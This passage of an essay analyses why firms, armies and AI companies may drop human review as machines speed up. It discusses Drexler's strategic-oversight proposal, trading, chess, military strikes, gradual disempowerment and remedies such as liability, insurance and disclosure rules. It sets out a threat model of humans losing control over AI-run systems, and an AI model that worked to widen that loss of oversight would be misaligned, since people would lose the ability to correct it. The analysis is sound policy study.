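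The formula supports this for slow projects. If a strategic choice takes a day and carrying out the plan takes 180, removing the person speeds things up by less than 1%. But if machines carry out the plan 100 times faster, in under two days, removing the person makes the whole cycle 1.6 times as fast. Drexler's distinction is therefore safest where outside events limit the speed of the plan, as in a clinical trial, and weakest in work such as AI research, where machines may speed up the whole plan.

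Trading fits Drexler's account well. Machines place the trades, while people can still decide which systems to run and what limits to set. But Knight had time to make those decisions slowly and didn't use it.

Chess is a harder case for Drexler's proposal. For some years, players did much as he proposes, choosing among moves that engines suggested, but eventually their choices began to make the play worse. Drexler could answer that a chess engine's options all serve the same goal. When options differ in whom they help or what they put at risk, a machine's better calculation doesn't determine which one people want.

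In the Iran war, leaders kept the strategic decisions, but that didn't help much. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that they had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The strike on the school also shows how the fast pace of tactical decisions can spread to decisions that don't need it. A building doesn't move, so someone could have looked at recent images first, although commanders may want to hit many sites before an enemy can empty them.

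Pistillo and colleagues report that people inside AI companies still set the general direction of research and make the main decisions about whether to train or release a model. Drexler predicted this. But Pistillo and colleagues expect it to change soon because agents are getting better at proposing experiments. They also report that companies expect to reach AI development without people between 2027 and 2028.

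### Gradual disempowerment

The leaders Drexler describes keep their authority unless something dislodges them, and competition might. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms with strict human oversight would fall behind firms that let AI systems decide. People could lose influence this way without anyone intending it or any AI system seizing power.

The argument also applies to economies and governments. These serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need human work. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the state were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead. Losses in one area would also worsen losses in others, since companies could use their new wealth to influence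 the laws meant to restrain them.

People might not notice the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and a similar scenario for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A serious accident, a shortage of chips or a political backlash could stop it partway. This objection weakens the forecast for society more than a single firm's incentive to remove people. Even if progress stopped with machines at ten times their starting speed, removing the person in the running example would still more than double the speed of a cycle.

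Extending the argument from one firm to a whole society is uncertain for another reason. The formula shows what a firm gains by removing a person when human time is the bottleneck and that person adds little. But firms that remove people too early, and pay for the accidents, would lose ground to more careful rivals.

### What could hold the incentive back

Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Measures against this pressure have to make unreviewed work less profitable or remove the reward for speed.

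The law can make a firm pay for the harm it causes others. In the accident example, full liability would make the firm keep the person. After Knight's losses, the SEC fined the company $12 million in the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013). The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so the requirement to have controls probably matters more than the penalty. Armies face weaker rules. Hudson complains in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that nothing obliges the Pentagon to pause and allow an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Some proposed laws would go further and directly impose a human pace.

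Insurance could correct the mistake of a firm that has seen no accident yet. An insurer covering 1,000 such firms would see about 100 accidents by the time each had run 1,000 cycles, and would include them in its premiums. Insurance works less well if the firms all use the same AI model, because one flaw could cause accidents at many of them at once.

Customers may insist on human review, but they would have to pay for it. If firms earn in proportion to their output, reviewed work must sell for 2.1 times the price of unreviewed work to earn as much when machines are ten times faster, and for 12 times the price when they are 100 times faster. Customers might pay that much more for a surgeon's judgement, but probably not for a routine software repair.

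Rivals could also agree to keep people in their work cycles, so that none loses business by doing it. Exchanges could make speed matter less by changing the rules of trading. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges process orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier would bring no advantage. This would end the race between machines but would not bring people back, because nobody can judge a trade in a tenth of a second.

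Each party to an agreement would gain by secretly breaking it, so the others need a way to check. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report to the US government, by a common standard, how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI agents. Each company now chooses what to disclose and how to measure it, and a rival could not tell from these figures whether people still make the decisions.
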